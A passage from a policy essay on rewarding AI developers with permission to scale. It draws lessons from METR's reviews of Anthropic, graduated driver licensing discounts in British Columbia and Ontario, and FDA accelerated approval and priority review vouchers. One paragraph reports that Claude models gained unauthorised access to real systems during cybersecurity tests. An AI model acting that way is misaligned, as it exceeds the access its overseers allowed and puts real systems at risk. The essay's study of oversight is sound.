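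METR did reveal one useful difference between what Anthropic believed and what it published. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Gujarat's auditors also favoured numbers just below a limit. Although Anthropic, unlike many of them, had a real estimate behind its statement and thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, few readers would have guessed 1.97 from its wording.

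The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR could not stop a training run or a release in either assessment, and embedding its staff did not change that. The federal government can block a release, but METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to act.

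Having to show records to an outsider can still lead a company to find problems it missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

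### Whether METR is independent enough

Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars. Some of its staff have close friends at the companies they assess. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic could also end METR's access if METR became too troublesome.

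Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that pay also threatens evaluators' independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator doing similar work beside its employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's backers pay evaluators as much as its staff, he thinks their independence suffers in a different way. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. Amodei had compared it to bank supervision, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them to be.

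Despite these ties, METR has published two reviews that an evaluator seeking only to please Anthropic would not have published. In May 2026, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. The October review was also blunt.

But Anthropic did not lose permission to do anything because of these criticisms. If METR could stop Anthropic from starting a training run worth billions of dollars, Anthropic would have far more reason to pressure METR or replace it with a friendlier evaluator. The audit firms in Gujarat show that an assessor's honesty can change with the arrangement it works under. So METR's good record as an adviser is only weak evidence of how it would behave as a gatekeeper.

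Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and spot "overly-friendly evaluators". METR came closer to this in a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. Apart from exceptions it noted, METR redacted nothing important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). When METR later studied how Anthropic improves its models, the company was much less willing to make the evidence public. Evaluators will probably meet this resistance most often when they study fast progress, which is when a rule on scaling depends on their work.

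A government could instead collect a levy from developers, use it to pay evaluators competitive salaries, and assign evaluators to developers. This would remove the developer's power to dismiss its assessor, as the Gujarat experiment did. The main obstacle is that few people can do the work. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year in Gujarat, while frontier AI has only a handful of evaluators with comparable expertise. Random assignment achieves little if there are only two or three evaluators to choose from and they all hope to work for the same companies.

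### Who writes the standard

Even an independent assessor must apply someone's standard, and the largest AI companies have helped write those under discussion. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming start-ups. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its leading firms bend regulation to their own advantage. Amodei replied that the California transparency law his company had backed exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million.

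Karpf makes the charge from the opposite political direction. He accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, but says that Anthropic's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is leading the race and preparing to go public. For example, Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would prefer regulators to enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

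Amodei replied most fully in October 2026, in an exchange with the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic business, including strict filters on biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of the California law than the one that passed. These examples make it hard to believe that the company's safety policy is only a commercial strategy. But they don't settle whether a particular standard favours the company, because people can sincerely support a rule that suits them.

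A standard can favour large companies by being too expensive for small ones. If an assessment costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million spends 20%. Governments can largely fix this by exempting companies that don't build the most capable models and charging the rest in proportion to revenue. Designing the fees carefully is therefore a better response to Sacks's objection than having no assessment.

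A standard can also be too easy for the companies that wrote it, and this danger is greater when passing brings permission to scale. Calvin criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. In Mowshowitz's account, the bill was stronger in some ways than a rival bill, but it would have overridden much state law, and Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a company's systems. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Exempting start-ups would not fix this kind of weakness, because the rule would still require too little of the largest developers.

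Regulators can't simply exclude those developers from the drafting, because the developers hold most of the evidence about what their models do and which safeguards work. This is another reason to publish that evidence. Cotra notes that scientists outside the companies would also suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less from going faster, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently. They know too little about what happens inside the labs to argue for their view effectively.

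## New drivers and early release for training

No AI regulator has rewarded enough developers with permission to scale to learn whether those developers were safer afterwards. Licensing authorities in Canada have tested a similar reward on hundreds of thousands of new drivers. They let learners who took an approved course drive alone sooner, and then counted the crashes.

### How a staged licence works

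Graduated driver licensing, which New Zealand was the first to adopt, lets beginners gain experience in fairly safe conditions before they face dangerous ones. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) describes three stages. A learner may drive only with a fully licensed adult in the car. In the restricted stage, the driver may drive unsupervised but not, for example, late at night or with several passengers. A full licence removes these limits.

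In Ontario, a 16-year-old who passes a vision test and a written test becomes a learner, waits 12 months, then takes a road test on city streets. After another 12 months, the driver may take a second road test that includes highways. Each waiting period is a flat limit, because it applies however skilled the driver is, and each test is a gate. But Ontario takes four months off the first wait for learners who complete an approved course. This reduction is conditional permission, because earning a safety credential gives the learner earlier access to a riskier activity.

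### Fewer crashes at 16, more at 18

Staged licensing as a whole seems to work. Russell and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found fewer crashes in every place that had adopted it. In the five studies that measured all crashes among 16-year-olds relative to population, the median fall in the first year was 15.5%. The median fall for injury crashes was 21%.

Most of these studies compared whole populations before and after a new law, so other changes may account for part of the improvement. Nobody has run a randomised trial, and a later overview, *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, still relied on Russell and colleagues for its main evidence. But stricter laws were associated with larger gains. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found that American states with the best-rated laws had 30% fewer fatal crashes among drivers aged 15 to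 17 than states with the worst-rated laws.

Staged licensing may reduce new drivers' crashes more by making them wait longer to drive alone than by testing them. The fullest evidence comes from British Columbia, where the public insurer, ICBC, also licenses drivers. According to ICBC's *Graduated Licensing* (2006), crashes in the first year after a driver got a learner's licence fell by 26% under the staged system, mainly because people spent longer driving with an adult beside them. In their first year of driving alone, they crashed about 5% more often than beginners had before the staged system. A tougher road test, introduced at the end of 2000, made no detectable difference to crashes during that first year of solo driving.

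In 2011 a national study by Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall raised a more serious doubt. It found opposite effects at different ages among American drivers aged 16 to 19 (*Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results*, 2011). Programmes that restricted both night driving and passengers were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes at 16 but 12% more at 18 (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*). The rise would cancel the fall if 18-year-olds had started with about 2.2 times as many fatal crashes as 16-year-olds.

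One possible reason is that teenagers who drive less at 16 have less experience at 18, so the law postpones some of the risk. Another is that most American states apply the rules only to people under 18. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* describes the theory that some teenagers avoid the rules by waiting until they turn 18, and then start driving alone with little preparation.

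The second explanation has some support. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) studied 136,643 people and found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to follow the rules and take training, did better in licence tests than applicants aged 18 to 24, who were exempt. People who put off learning may differ in other ways, so this doesn't settle the dispute.

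A government can close the loophole by covering older beginners too. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) explains that British Columbia's rules apply to beginners of any age, and that Australian rules typically apply to all those under 25. In British Columbia, the reduction in crashes shrank with time but was still about 12% over the first four years after a driver got a learner's licence, so the system did more than postpone crashes.

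### What happened to drivers who earned early release

When British Columbia introduced staged licensing in 1998, learners had to wait six months before driving alone, or three if they completed an approved course. Officials assumed that the benefits of a good course would outweigh the lost practice.

Among drivers who got their first solo licence in 2001 or 2002, those who had used the training discount had 38.0 crashes per 100 driver-years in their first year of driving alone, compared with 29.6 for the others. The discount group was younger, but after allowing for age and sex its crash rate was still about 26% higher. The gap was almost the same for crashes that injured someone.

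In 2003 the province lengthened the learner stage to 12 months, or nine with the course, and required learners on the course to log 60 hours of practice, twice as many as before. It kept the three-month reduction for taking the course, hoping it would matter less in a longer stage. The gap narrowed but didn't close.

| Drivers and period | Crash rate of the discount group compared with other drivers |
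|---|---|
| Original rules, first year alone, adjusted for age and sex | 26% higher |
| The same, also adjusted for time spent as a learner | 14% higher |
| Original rules, first 90 days alone, adjusted for age and sex | 40% higher |
| 2003 rules, first 90 days alone, adjusted for age and sex | 24% higher |
| The same, also adjusted for time spent as a learner | 4% lower, but possibly due to chance |

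Lost practice therefore seems to explain much of the harm, and under the 2003 rules it could explain all of it. The last result is too imprecise to show that the course helped, because it is compatible with anything from a 25% lower crash rate to a 21% higher one. ICBC recommended ending the discount while continuing to improve the course.

*Driver Training and Examination* (2023), by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, gives average collision rates for restricted drivers from 2013 to 2022, leaving out the two worst pandemic years. Of those who took the course and used the discount to shorten the 12-month wait, 4.8% had a collision. The rate was 3.7% for those who took the course but waited the full 12 months, and 2.7% for those who took no course.

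Nearly half of the gap between the first and last groups therefore appears among drivers who gained no time, so the discount can't have caused that part. Either the course made people worse drivers, which seems unlikely, or the people who take courses would have had more collisions anyway.

Nova Scotia also offered three months off for driver education and found no safety benefit. Restricted drivers who had taken a course crashed no less often than beginners did before the province introduced staged licensing. However, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research body, found "positive but modest effects" from driver education in Manitoba and Oregon.

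### The drivers who want the reward most

Self-selection is the main rival explanation for all these results. Learners chose whether to seek the discount, and in British Columbia many said they took the course partly to get their licence sooner. The discount may therefore have attracted people who were especially eager to drive alone and who might have crashed more even without it.

Ontario has evidence that they did differ. In a 2014 survey of about 1,000 young drivers, those who had shortened their learner stage were 35% to 65% more likely to take risks such as speeding or texting at the wheel. The transport ministry also found in 2016 that they drove further each month. Once the ministry adjusted for distance, the three groups had similar rates of fatal and serious crashes in their second year, but distance did not explain the higher rates in the first year. The Office of the Auditor General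 of Ontario's *Follow-Up on the 2023 Performance Audit* (2025) records the ministry's newer view that the higher early rates are probably due to more driving. Surveys in British Columbia had not found the amount of driving to be a major factor, so this explanation is still uncertain.

Self-selection makes the course look less harmful, but it is a weak defense of the discount. If it is the whole explanation, the authorities were giving early permission to the drivers most likely to crash. A regulator wants permission to go to the safest applicants, but the people who work hardest to get it are those who want it most, perhaps because they plan to use it heavily.

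Extra driving also resembles the rebound that can cancel a safety gain. Suppose a course makes a driver 10% less likely to crash per kilometre, but the driver covers 40% more kilometres because they got their licence early. They will have 26% more crashes (0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26). Other people on the road are worse off, even though the course worked and the test result was accurate.

An AI developer that is desperate to scale would be a similar applicant. It might do more safety work than a developer with modest plans and earn its permission honestly, but then use that permission to add more risk than the modest developer would.

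### Better at passing the test

In British Columbia, 75% of the discount group passed their first road test at the first attempt, compared with 62% of the others. In general, drivers who passed at the first attempt had a 20% lower crash rate in their first year of driving alone than those who needed three or more attempts. Yet the discount group had a worse crash record than the others.

So a test can be a fairly good guide to individual drivers and still mislead an assessor about a group that has prepared for it. The courses may have concentrated on what examiners look for, or taught real skills that could not make up for three months of missed practice. Either way, an official who judged the discount by test results would have considered it a success.

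Ontario's auditors sent undercover students to 14 driving schools that they considered high-risk, and 11 issued certificates to students who had not completed the required ten hours in a car. Four students had stopped after less than an hour. The transport ministry stopped its own undercover checks in 2020. When it resumed them in 2025, it found that the rate of non-compliance with its training standards was nearly 40%.

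Some instructors followed examiners' cars to learn the test routes and then drilled their students on those streets. Learners could also choose where to take the test, and many city drivers went to quieter towns. Of the people who took road tests in Guelph, 34% came from Brampton, 71 kilometres away, and only 14% came from Guelph. Brampton drivers who took their test elsewhere later had a collision rate of 3.8%, compared with 3.1% for those who took it in Brampton. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this gap if easier tests let weaker drivers pass.

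The authorities also weakened the test. In January 2022 Ontario shortened its highway test to clear a pandemic backlog, dropping parallel parking, three-point turns and other elements. It kept the short version after clearing the backlog that autumn. The ministry argued that the short test worked as well as the long one because the pass rate had stayed at about 71%. But the company that ran the tests aimed for a pass rate of 65% to 75% and reviewed examiners whose pass rates were far from the average, so the overall rate would probably have stayed steady even if standards had changed.

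AI assessors could face the same pressure. If a few evaluators have a queue of expensive training runs waiting for approval, shortening the assessment is the quickest way to clear it. A stable approval rate would be poor evidence that the shorter assessment is good enough.

### Permission that depends on a clean record

British Columbia also makes progress to a full licence depend on how people behave once they can drive alone. Under its original rules, a driver had to accumulate 18 months in the restricted stage before taking the final test. Since October 2003, drivers have needed 24 consecutive months without a driving ban. Someone who gets a short ban after 20 months has to start the 24 months again instead of completing the remaining four. A ban therefore sets drivers back further the closer they are to a full licence.

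This condition has two advantages over a course certificate. It covers months of ordinary driving instead of one day in front of an examiner, and a driver who does badly gets less freedom instead of only missing a bonus. Police and courts also help decide what goes on the record, so a driver can't keep it clean just by staying quiet, whereas a lab often can if no one else knows about its accidents.

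Driving records do carry information about risk. In Ontario in 2022, drivers with two or more suspensions in the previous year had 3.4 fatal collisions per 10,000 drivers, about six times the general rate. The rate for these drivers is erratic (it was 10.4 the year before), but it was far above average in every year the auditors examined.

That makes a bad record a sensible reason to hold someone back. It doesn't prove that the threat of delay makes people drive better, and ICBC had too little data in 2006 to measure the effect of the 2003 rule. The case for clean-record rules is therefore plausible but much less well tested than the case against time discounts.

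### How far the comparison goes

British Columbia rewarded a training credential by shortening the supervised period that was keeping people safe. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by letting a developer with a good safety case skip part of the testing or monitoring of its next model. It would do better to offer a reward that leaves those protections in place. ICBC made a similar point when it wrote that incentives should "motivate safe driving behaviours and not simply to motivate earlier mobility".

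The comparison is weaker in other respects. Drivers do not compete for licences, so a teenager who gets one early takes nothing from those who wait. A developer that gets early permission may take customers and researchers from its rivals, which gives all of them more reason to cut corners. A new driver's risk also falls with practice, and by the end of four years of driving alone, the two groups in British Columbia were crashing at similar rates. A developer that scales, by contrast, keeps moving on to models that nobody has experience with.

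The largest difference between drivers and AI companies is the amount of evidence available. British Columbia could detect a 26% gap because it had about 55,000 new solo drivers in two years and thousands of crashes, mostly minor. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and a regulator can't wait for thousands of catastrophes to learn which of them deserved permission.

The discount was not withdrawn quickly, despite plentiful evidence against it. By 1999, researchers had reported higher crash rates among drivers released early. In 2025, the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry had made "little or no progress" on reassessing its discount, and learners could still use it.

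## Medicines approved before the proof is complete

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, normally wants proof that a drug works before it goes on sale. In 1992, during the HIV/AIDS crisis, it created a faster route called accelerated approval, because people were dying before long trials could finish. This route lets a company rely on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company can then sell the drug, but must run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw it if the trial fails or the company neglects the trial.

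A drug qualifies for accelerated approval because patients with a serious disease need it and the early results look good, regardless of the company's own safety record. Accelerated approval therefore tests provisional permission, in which a developer goes ahead before supplying the rest of the evidence. It can't show whether rewarding safe developers makes them safer.

Early approval depends on a reliable surrogate. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that a surrogate has to predict how patients' health will change after treatment, not just correlate with their health. LDL cholesterol meets this standard for heart disease, and the FDA accepts it even for regular approval. Tumour shrinkage is a weaker guide to survival, because the tumour can grow back or the drug's side effects can do as much harm as the cancer.

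### What the later trials found

The FDA approves each drug for particular uses, so researchers usually count uses instead of drugs. Most accelerated approvals are for cancer. In 2019 Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim examined 93 cancer uses that the FDA had given accelerated approval by 2017, and found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19 of them, or about 20%. Many of the other trials had not finished or had measured another surrogate.

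Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 cancer drug uses given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, which gave every company at least five years to finish its trial. Trials had shown longer life or better quality of life for 43% of the uses and neither for 41%. Trials were still under way for the remaining 15%, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). The FDA had nevertheless converted 63% of the 46 uses to regular approval, so at least nine received it without evidence of either benefit.

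BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* calls it a misreading to conclude, as some commentators did, that about half of these drugs are useless. The objection is fair, because a drug that holds a cancer back for several months may be worth taking even if it doesn't extend life. Patients in a trial's comparison group also sometimes switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which can hide a gain in survival.

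The strongest argument for accelerated approval is that it gets good drugs to patients years earlier. Early successes included HIV drugs and imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one type of leukaemia. The drug company Merck says accelerated approval made its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

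Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) made a similar estimate for Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. About 179,000 people on Medicare received early access to drugs for 90 cancer uses approved between 2012 and 2020. They gained about 76,000 years of life in total, and Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion.

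Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of that gain. Another 41 did not extend life, and four seem to have shortened it. A defender of the route can reply that a gamble on early evidence should be expected to produce such uneven results. Nobody knew in advance which three drugs would do so well, and a regulator that insisted on proof would have delayed them along with the failures.

This is a good argument when the failures do little harm compared with the good the successes do. The patients who took an ineffective cancer drug were already seriously ill, often had few other options, and could refuse the treatment. The harm was mostly limited to them and their insurers. An AI developer that scaled on provisional permission could do great harm to people who had never agreed to the risk, and one catastrophe might outweigh all the early successes.

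### Why weak drugs stay provisional for longer

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers all 278 applications that the FDA's main drug centre had granted accelerated approval since 1992. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those were past their original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. The public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose trials were overdue.

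Most companies were not late, but the drugs that stay provisional longest tend to be less useful. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually won regular approval. The uses with a survival benefit took a median of 2.2 years to win that approval, and the others took 3.7 years. Naci and colleagues found a similar gap for breast cancer, where uses with a survival benefit averaged 16 months before conversion or withdrawal and those without one averaged 36. More patients can therefore take the weaker drugs during the provisional period.

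Part of this gap would exist without any deliberate delay. A large benefit shows up in a trial sooner than a small one, so companies with excellent drugs can finish faster even if every company tries equally hard. But a company that expects poor results also has a financial reason to delay.

Suppose a drug earns $300 million a year and is approved until a trial of whether it works ends. If the drug works, the company keeps selling it whether the trial ends this year or next. If it doesn't, each year of delay brings in another $300 million. The average gain from a year's delay therefore rises with the company's doubts about its drug, from $60 million if it sees a 20% chance of failure to $240 million if it sees an 80% chance.

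A fixed expiry date would reverse this. If approval lapsed until the trial was complete, a year's delay would cost the first company $240 million on average in lost sales and the second only $60 million, so the company with the better drug would have the stronger reason to hurry. But patients would lose a good medicine whenever its trial ran late for an innocent reason. An AI regulator could accept that drawback more easily, because a lab waiting for permission to train its next model can usually keep selling its current one.

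Early approval also makes the missing evidence harder to collect. The USC Schaeffer Center (2025) notes that companies struggle to recruit patients for a trial once a drug is on the market. Someone who can get the drug from their own doctor has little reason to join a study that might assign them to something else. Doctors adopt these drugs quickly. Penn LDI's *Policy Recommendations for Strengthening the Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* cites a 23-percentage-point rise in prescribing immediately after accelerated approval.

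### Makena and Aduhelm

Makena, a hormone injection, is the best-known example of how hard it is to withdraw an approval. The FDA approved it in 2011 for women pregnant with one baby who had previously given birth too early. In the trial behind the approval, fewer of the treated women gave birth before 37 weeks. The FDA judged that this would probably mean healthier babies, and required a larger trial to check.

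The larger trial had started in 2009, before the approval, but took nearly a decade. Many American doctors already regarded the drug as standard care, and most of the women who enrolled lived in other countries. Blackwell and colleagues published the results, from about 1,700 women, in 2019. In the Makena group, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% in the placebo group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Babies in the Makena group were also no healthier than those in the placebo group.

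The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in 2020. The drug's maker, Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022 (Contemporary Pediatrics, *FDA officially withdraws approval of Makena*). Covis wanted to keep selling Makena, the only drug approved in the US to reduce the risk of pre-term birth, while it ran more studies (Fortune, 2023). In March 2023 the company announced a voluntary withdrawal. The FDA ordered the drug off the market in April, two and a half years after the first proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Makena had been on sale for about eight years before the trial result and stayed on sale for more than three years after it.

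None of these steps was outrageous. Covis was entitled to a hearing, and women at risk of losing a baby had nothing else to take. But approval had reversed the burden of proof. In 2011 the drug's sponsor had to persuade the FDA that Makena was likely to work, whereas by 2020 the FDA had to make the case that it didn't. An AI regulator could avoid this by granting permission that expires on a set date unless the developer makes a fresh case for renewing it.

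The approval of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was itself controversial. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, although its two main trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned. Biogen, its maker, initially charged $56,000 a year. A congressional investigation raised the possibility that the FDA had used the accelerated route to get around weak evidence of benefit. Biogen later abandoned the drug and its confirmatory trial, and the approval ended in November 2024.

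Some of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed called this use of the route a "salvage option" and considered it a sign that a drug would not earn full approval. Provisional permission is meant for applicants whose proof isn't ready yet, but it also appeals to those who have tried and failed to get it, so a regulator who offers it has to be able to tell the two groups apart.

The FDA seems to have managed this most of the time. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 drugs and found problems with three, which the FDA had approved despite the doubts of its own reviewers or outside advisers. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) identifies them as Aduhelm, eteplirsen (a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease) and the active ingredient in Makena. For two of them, the FDA relied on analyses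 that were not in the company's original plan.

### The 2022 reform

After the Aduhelm controversy, Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, and begin a faster withdrawal process if the company doesn't pursue the trial with "due diligence". FDA Law Blog's *When is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) describes these powers as new regulatory "teeth". Companies must also report their progress every 180 days instead of every year.

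The FDA has started to use these powers. In its 2025 guidance, the agency says that if it requires a confirmatory trial to be under way, it does not intend to approve the drug until it is (Clinical Leader, 2026). In 2024, it turned down an application because the main part of the confirmatory trial had not begun enrolling patients, according to Premier Research's *Accelerated Approval and Confirmatory Trials*.

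Starting trials earlier probably helps. Tibau and colleagues found that companies with a trial already running at the time of approval took a median of 2.8 years to win regular approval, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. But companies with better drugs may have been readier to start early, so the requirement might not save that much time. Also, 79% of the uses in the study already had a trial running at approval, including many approved long before the reform. Makena had one too, and that trial still took most of a decade.

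Withdrawal has become faster, at least in some cases. Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, was the first to go through the new process, after its confirmatory trial found more deaths among patients who took it. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and finished in February 2024, seven months later, compared with two and a half years for Makena. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026) lists Pepaxto among these recent withdrawals:

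| Drug | Year of accelerated approval | Date of withdrawal | Approximate time with approval | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocaliva (liver disease) | 2016 | November 2025 | 9 years | No confirmed benefit |
| Andexxa (reverses blood thinners) | 2018 | December 2025 | 7½ years | Blood clots in 14.6% of patients, against 6.9% with usual care |
| Tazverik (two cancers) | 2020 | June 2026 | 6 years | More new blood cancers |
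| Pepaxto (blood cancer) | 2021 | February 2024 | 3 years | More deaths |
| Elevidys (muscular dystrophy, patients who can't walk) | 2024 | January 2026 | 19 months | Deaths from liver failure |

These dates don't show that the reform caused the improvement. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 to 3.6 years among drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. IntuitionLabs counts 23 cancer withdrawals up to April 2023, 17 of them in the previous three years and mostly before the new law. The Elevidys approval is the only one in the table that came after the law, and the FDA withdrew it because patients died, without waiting for disappointing trial results.

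Most drugs approved since the reform have not had time to succeed or fail. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the changes have been popular with companies, insurers and patient groups, but this is based on only 15 interviews, and popularity does not show that the changes work. Citeline's *Confirmatory Studies For Rare Diseases Shouldn't Need To Start Before Accelerated Approval* reports that some companies and patient advocates fear firms would have to invest heavily in a rare disease trial before they knew whether the FDA would accept the surrogate.

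A larger problem is that the new powers apply only to accelerated approvals. If the FDA grants regular approval on a surrogate, the company doesn't have to run a confirmatory trial. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) summarises a study by Shkabari and colleagues of 385 approvals of cancer drugs for adults from 2006 to 2025. The share of approvals based mainly on overall survival fell from 40% in the first five years to 18.7% in the last five. The share based on response rate, the proportion of patients whose tumours shrink, rose from 10% to 42.6%. In recent years, most approvals that relied on surrogates were regular ones.

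The FDA used the accelerated route for 11 of its 70 cancer drug approvals in 2025, and for only one of the 38 that extended an existing drug to a new use. Some of the others had good evidence of longer survival, and doctors know more about a drug after years on the market. Still, strict conditions on provisional permission achieve little if a regulator grants full permission on similar evidence. An AI developer facing a demanding provisional scheme would have good reason to ask for full permission instead.

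### Deadlines for the reviewers

Since 1992, the FDA has also committed to decide most applications by a deadline, in return for fees that drug companies pay towards the cost of its reviews. Approval isn't automatic, since the agency can still reject an application on the last day. But everyone can see when the agency misses a deadline, whereas it may take years to discover that it decided too hastily.

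In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a new warning of the most serious type were 4.4 times as high. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, and the data were compatible with anything from 1.3 to 28 times.

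The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That would leave few drugs for comparison, and those few may differ in other ways. Carpenter and other colleagues studied the question again in 2012 with richer data. They again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later.

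The size of the effect is therefore doubtful, but its direction is believable. This matters for any scheme that rewards developers with quicker decisions, because assessors may make more mistakes when they decide faster.

### Faster review as a prize

In 2007 Congress created the priority review voucher to reward a company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease. The company can use the voucher to have any other drug reviewed in about six months instead of ten, or it can sell the voucher. Congress later added vouchers for rare childhood diseases and for defences against biological and other attacks.

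Unlike the driving discounts in Canada, the voucher gives the company a faster review of a second product, and the FDA still applies its usual standard to both products. A voucher is worth a lot to a company with a potential blockbuster, and one sold for $350 million in 2015. Prices fell to around $100 million as the FDA issued more of them, because the number of potential blockbusters is limited.

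Even so, vouchers don't seem to have produced much new research. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the evidence in 2020 and found only a few studies, which detected little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, though only one called them pivotal. Companies that benefit from a programme have a reason to praise it, so the studies deserve more weight. In one of them, Hwang and colleagues (2019) found that the childhood disease voucher did not change how many drugs began clinical trials, although drugs that had begun trials were more likely to reach the next stage.

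The voucher also rewarded work already done. Knight Therapeutics earned one in 2014 for miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis that doctors in India had been using for more than a decade, and sold the voucher for $125 million. The original law required only that the drug be new to the FDA. In 2017 Congress began requiring new clinical research for the tropical disease programme. An AI regulator would need a similar rule, or developers would gain permission to scale for safeguards they had built years earlier.

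In June 2025 the FDA introduced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. Holders can expect a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12, according to American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. Companies can earn a voucher by making a drug more affordable, moving its manufacture to the United States or meeting an unmet medical need. BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory, linking regulatory decisions to national security* notes that these criteria are not directly related to patient benefit.

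The first approval under the programme, in December 2025, was for a product that the FDA promoted as strengthening domestic antibiotic manufacturing. That month the FDA also gave a voucher to a company that had not asked for one, because of good late-stage trial results. Such an award may get a valuable drug to patients sooner, but it can't have motivated research the company had already finished.

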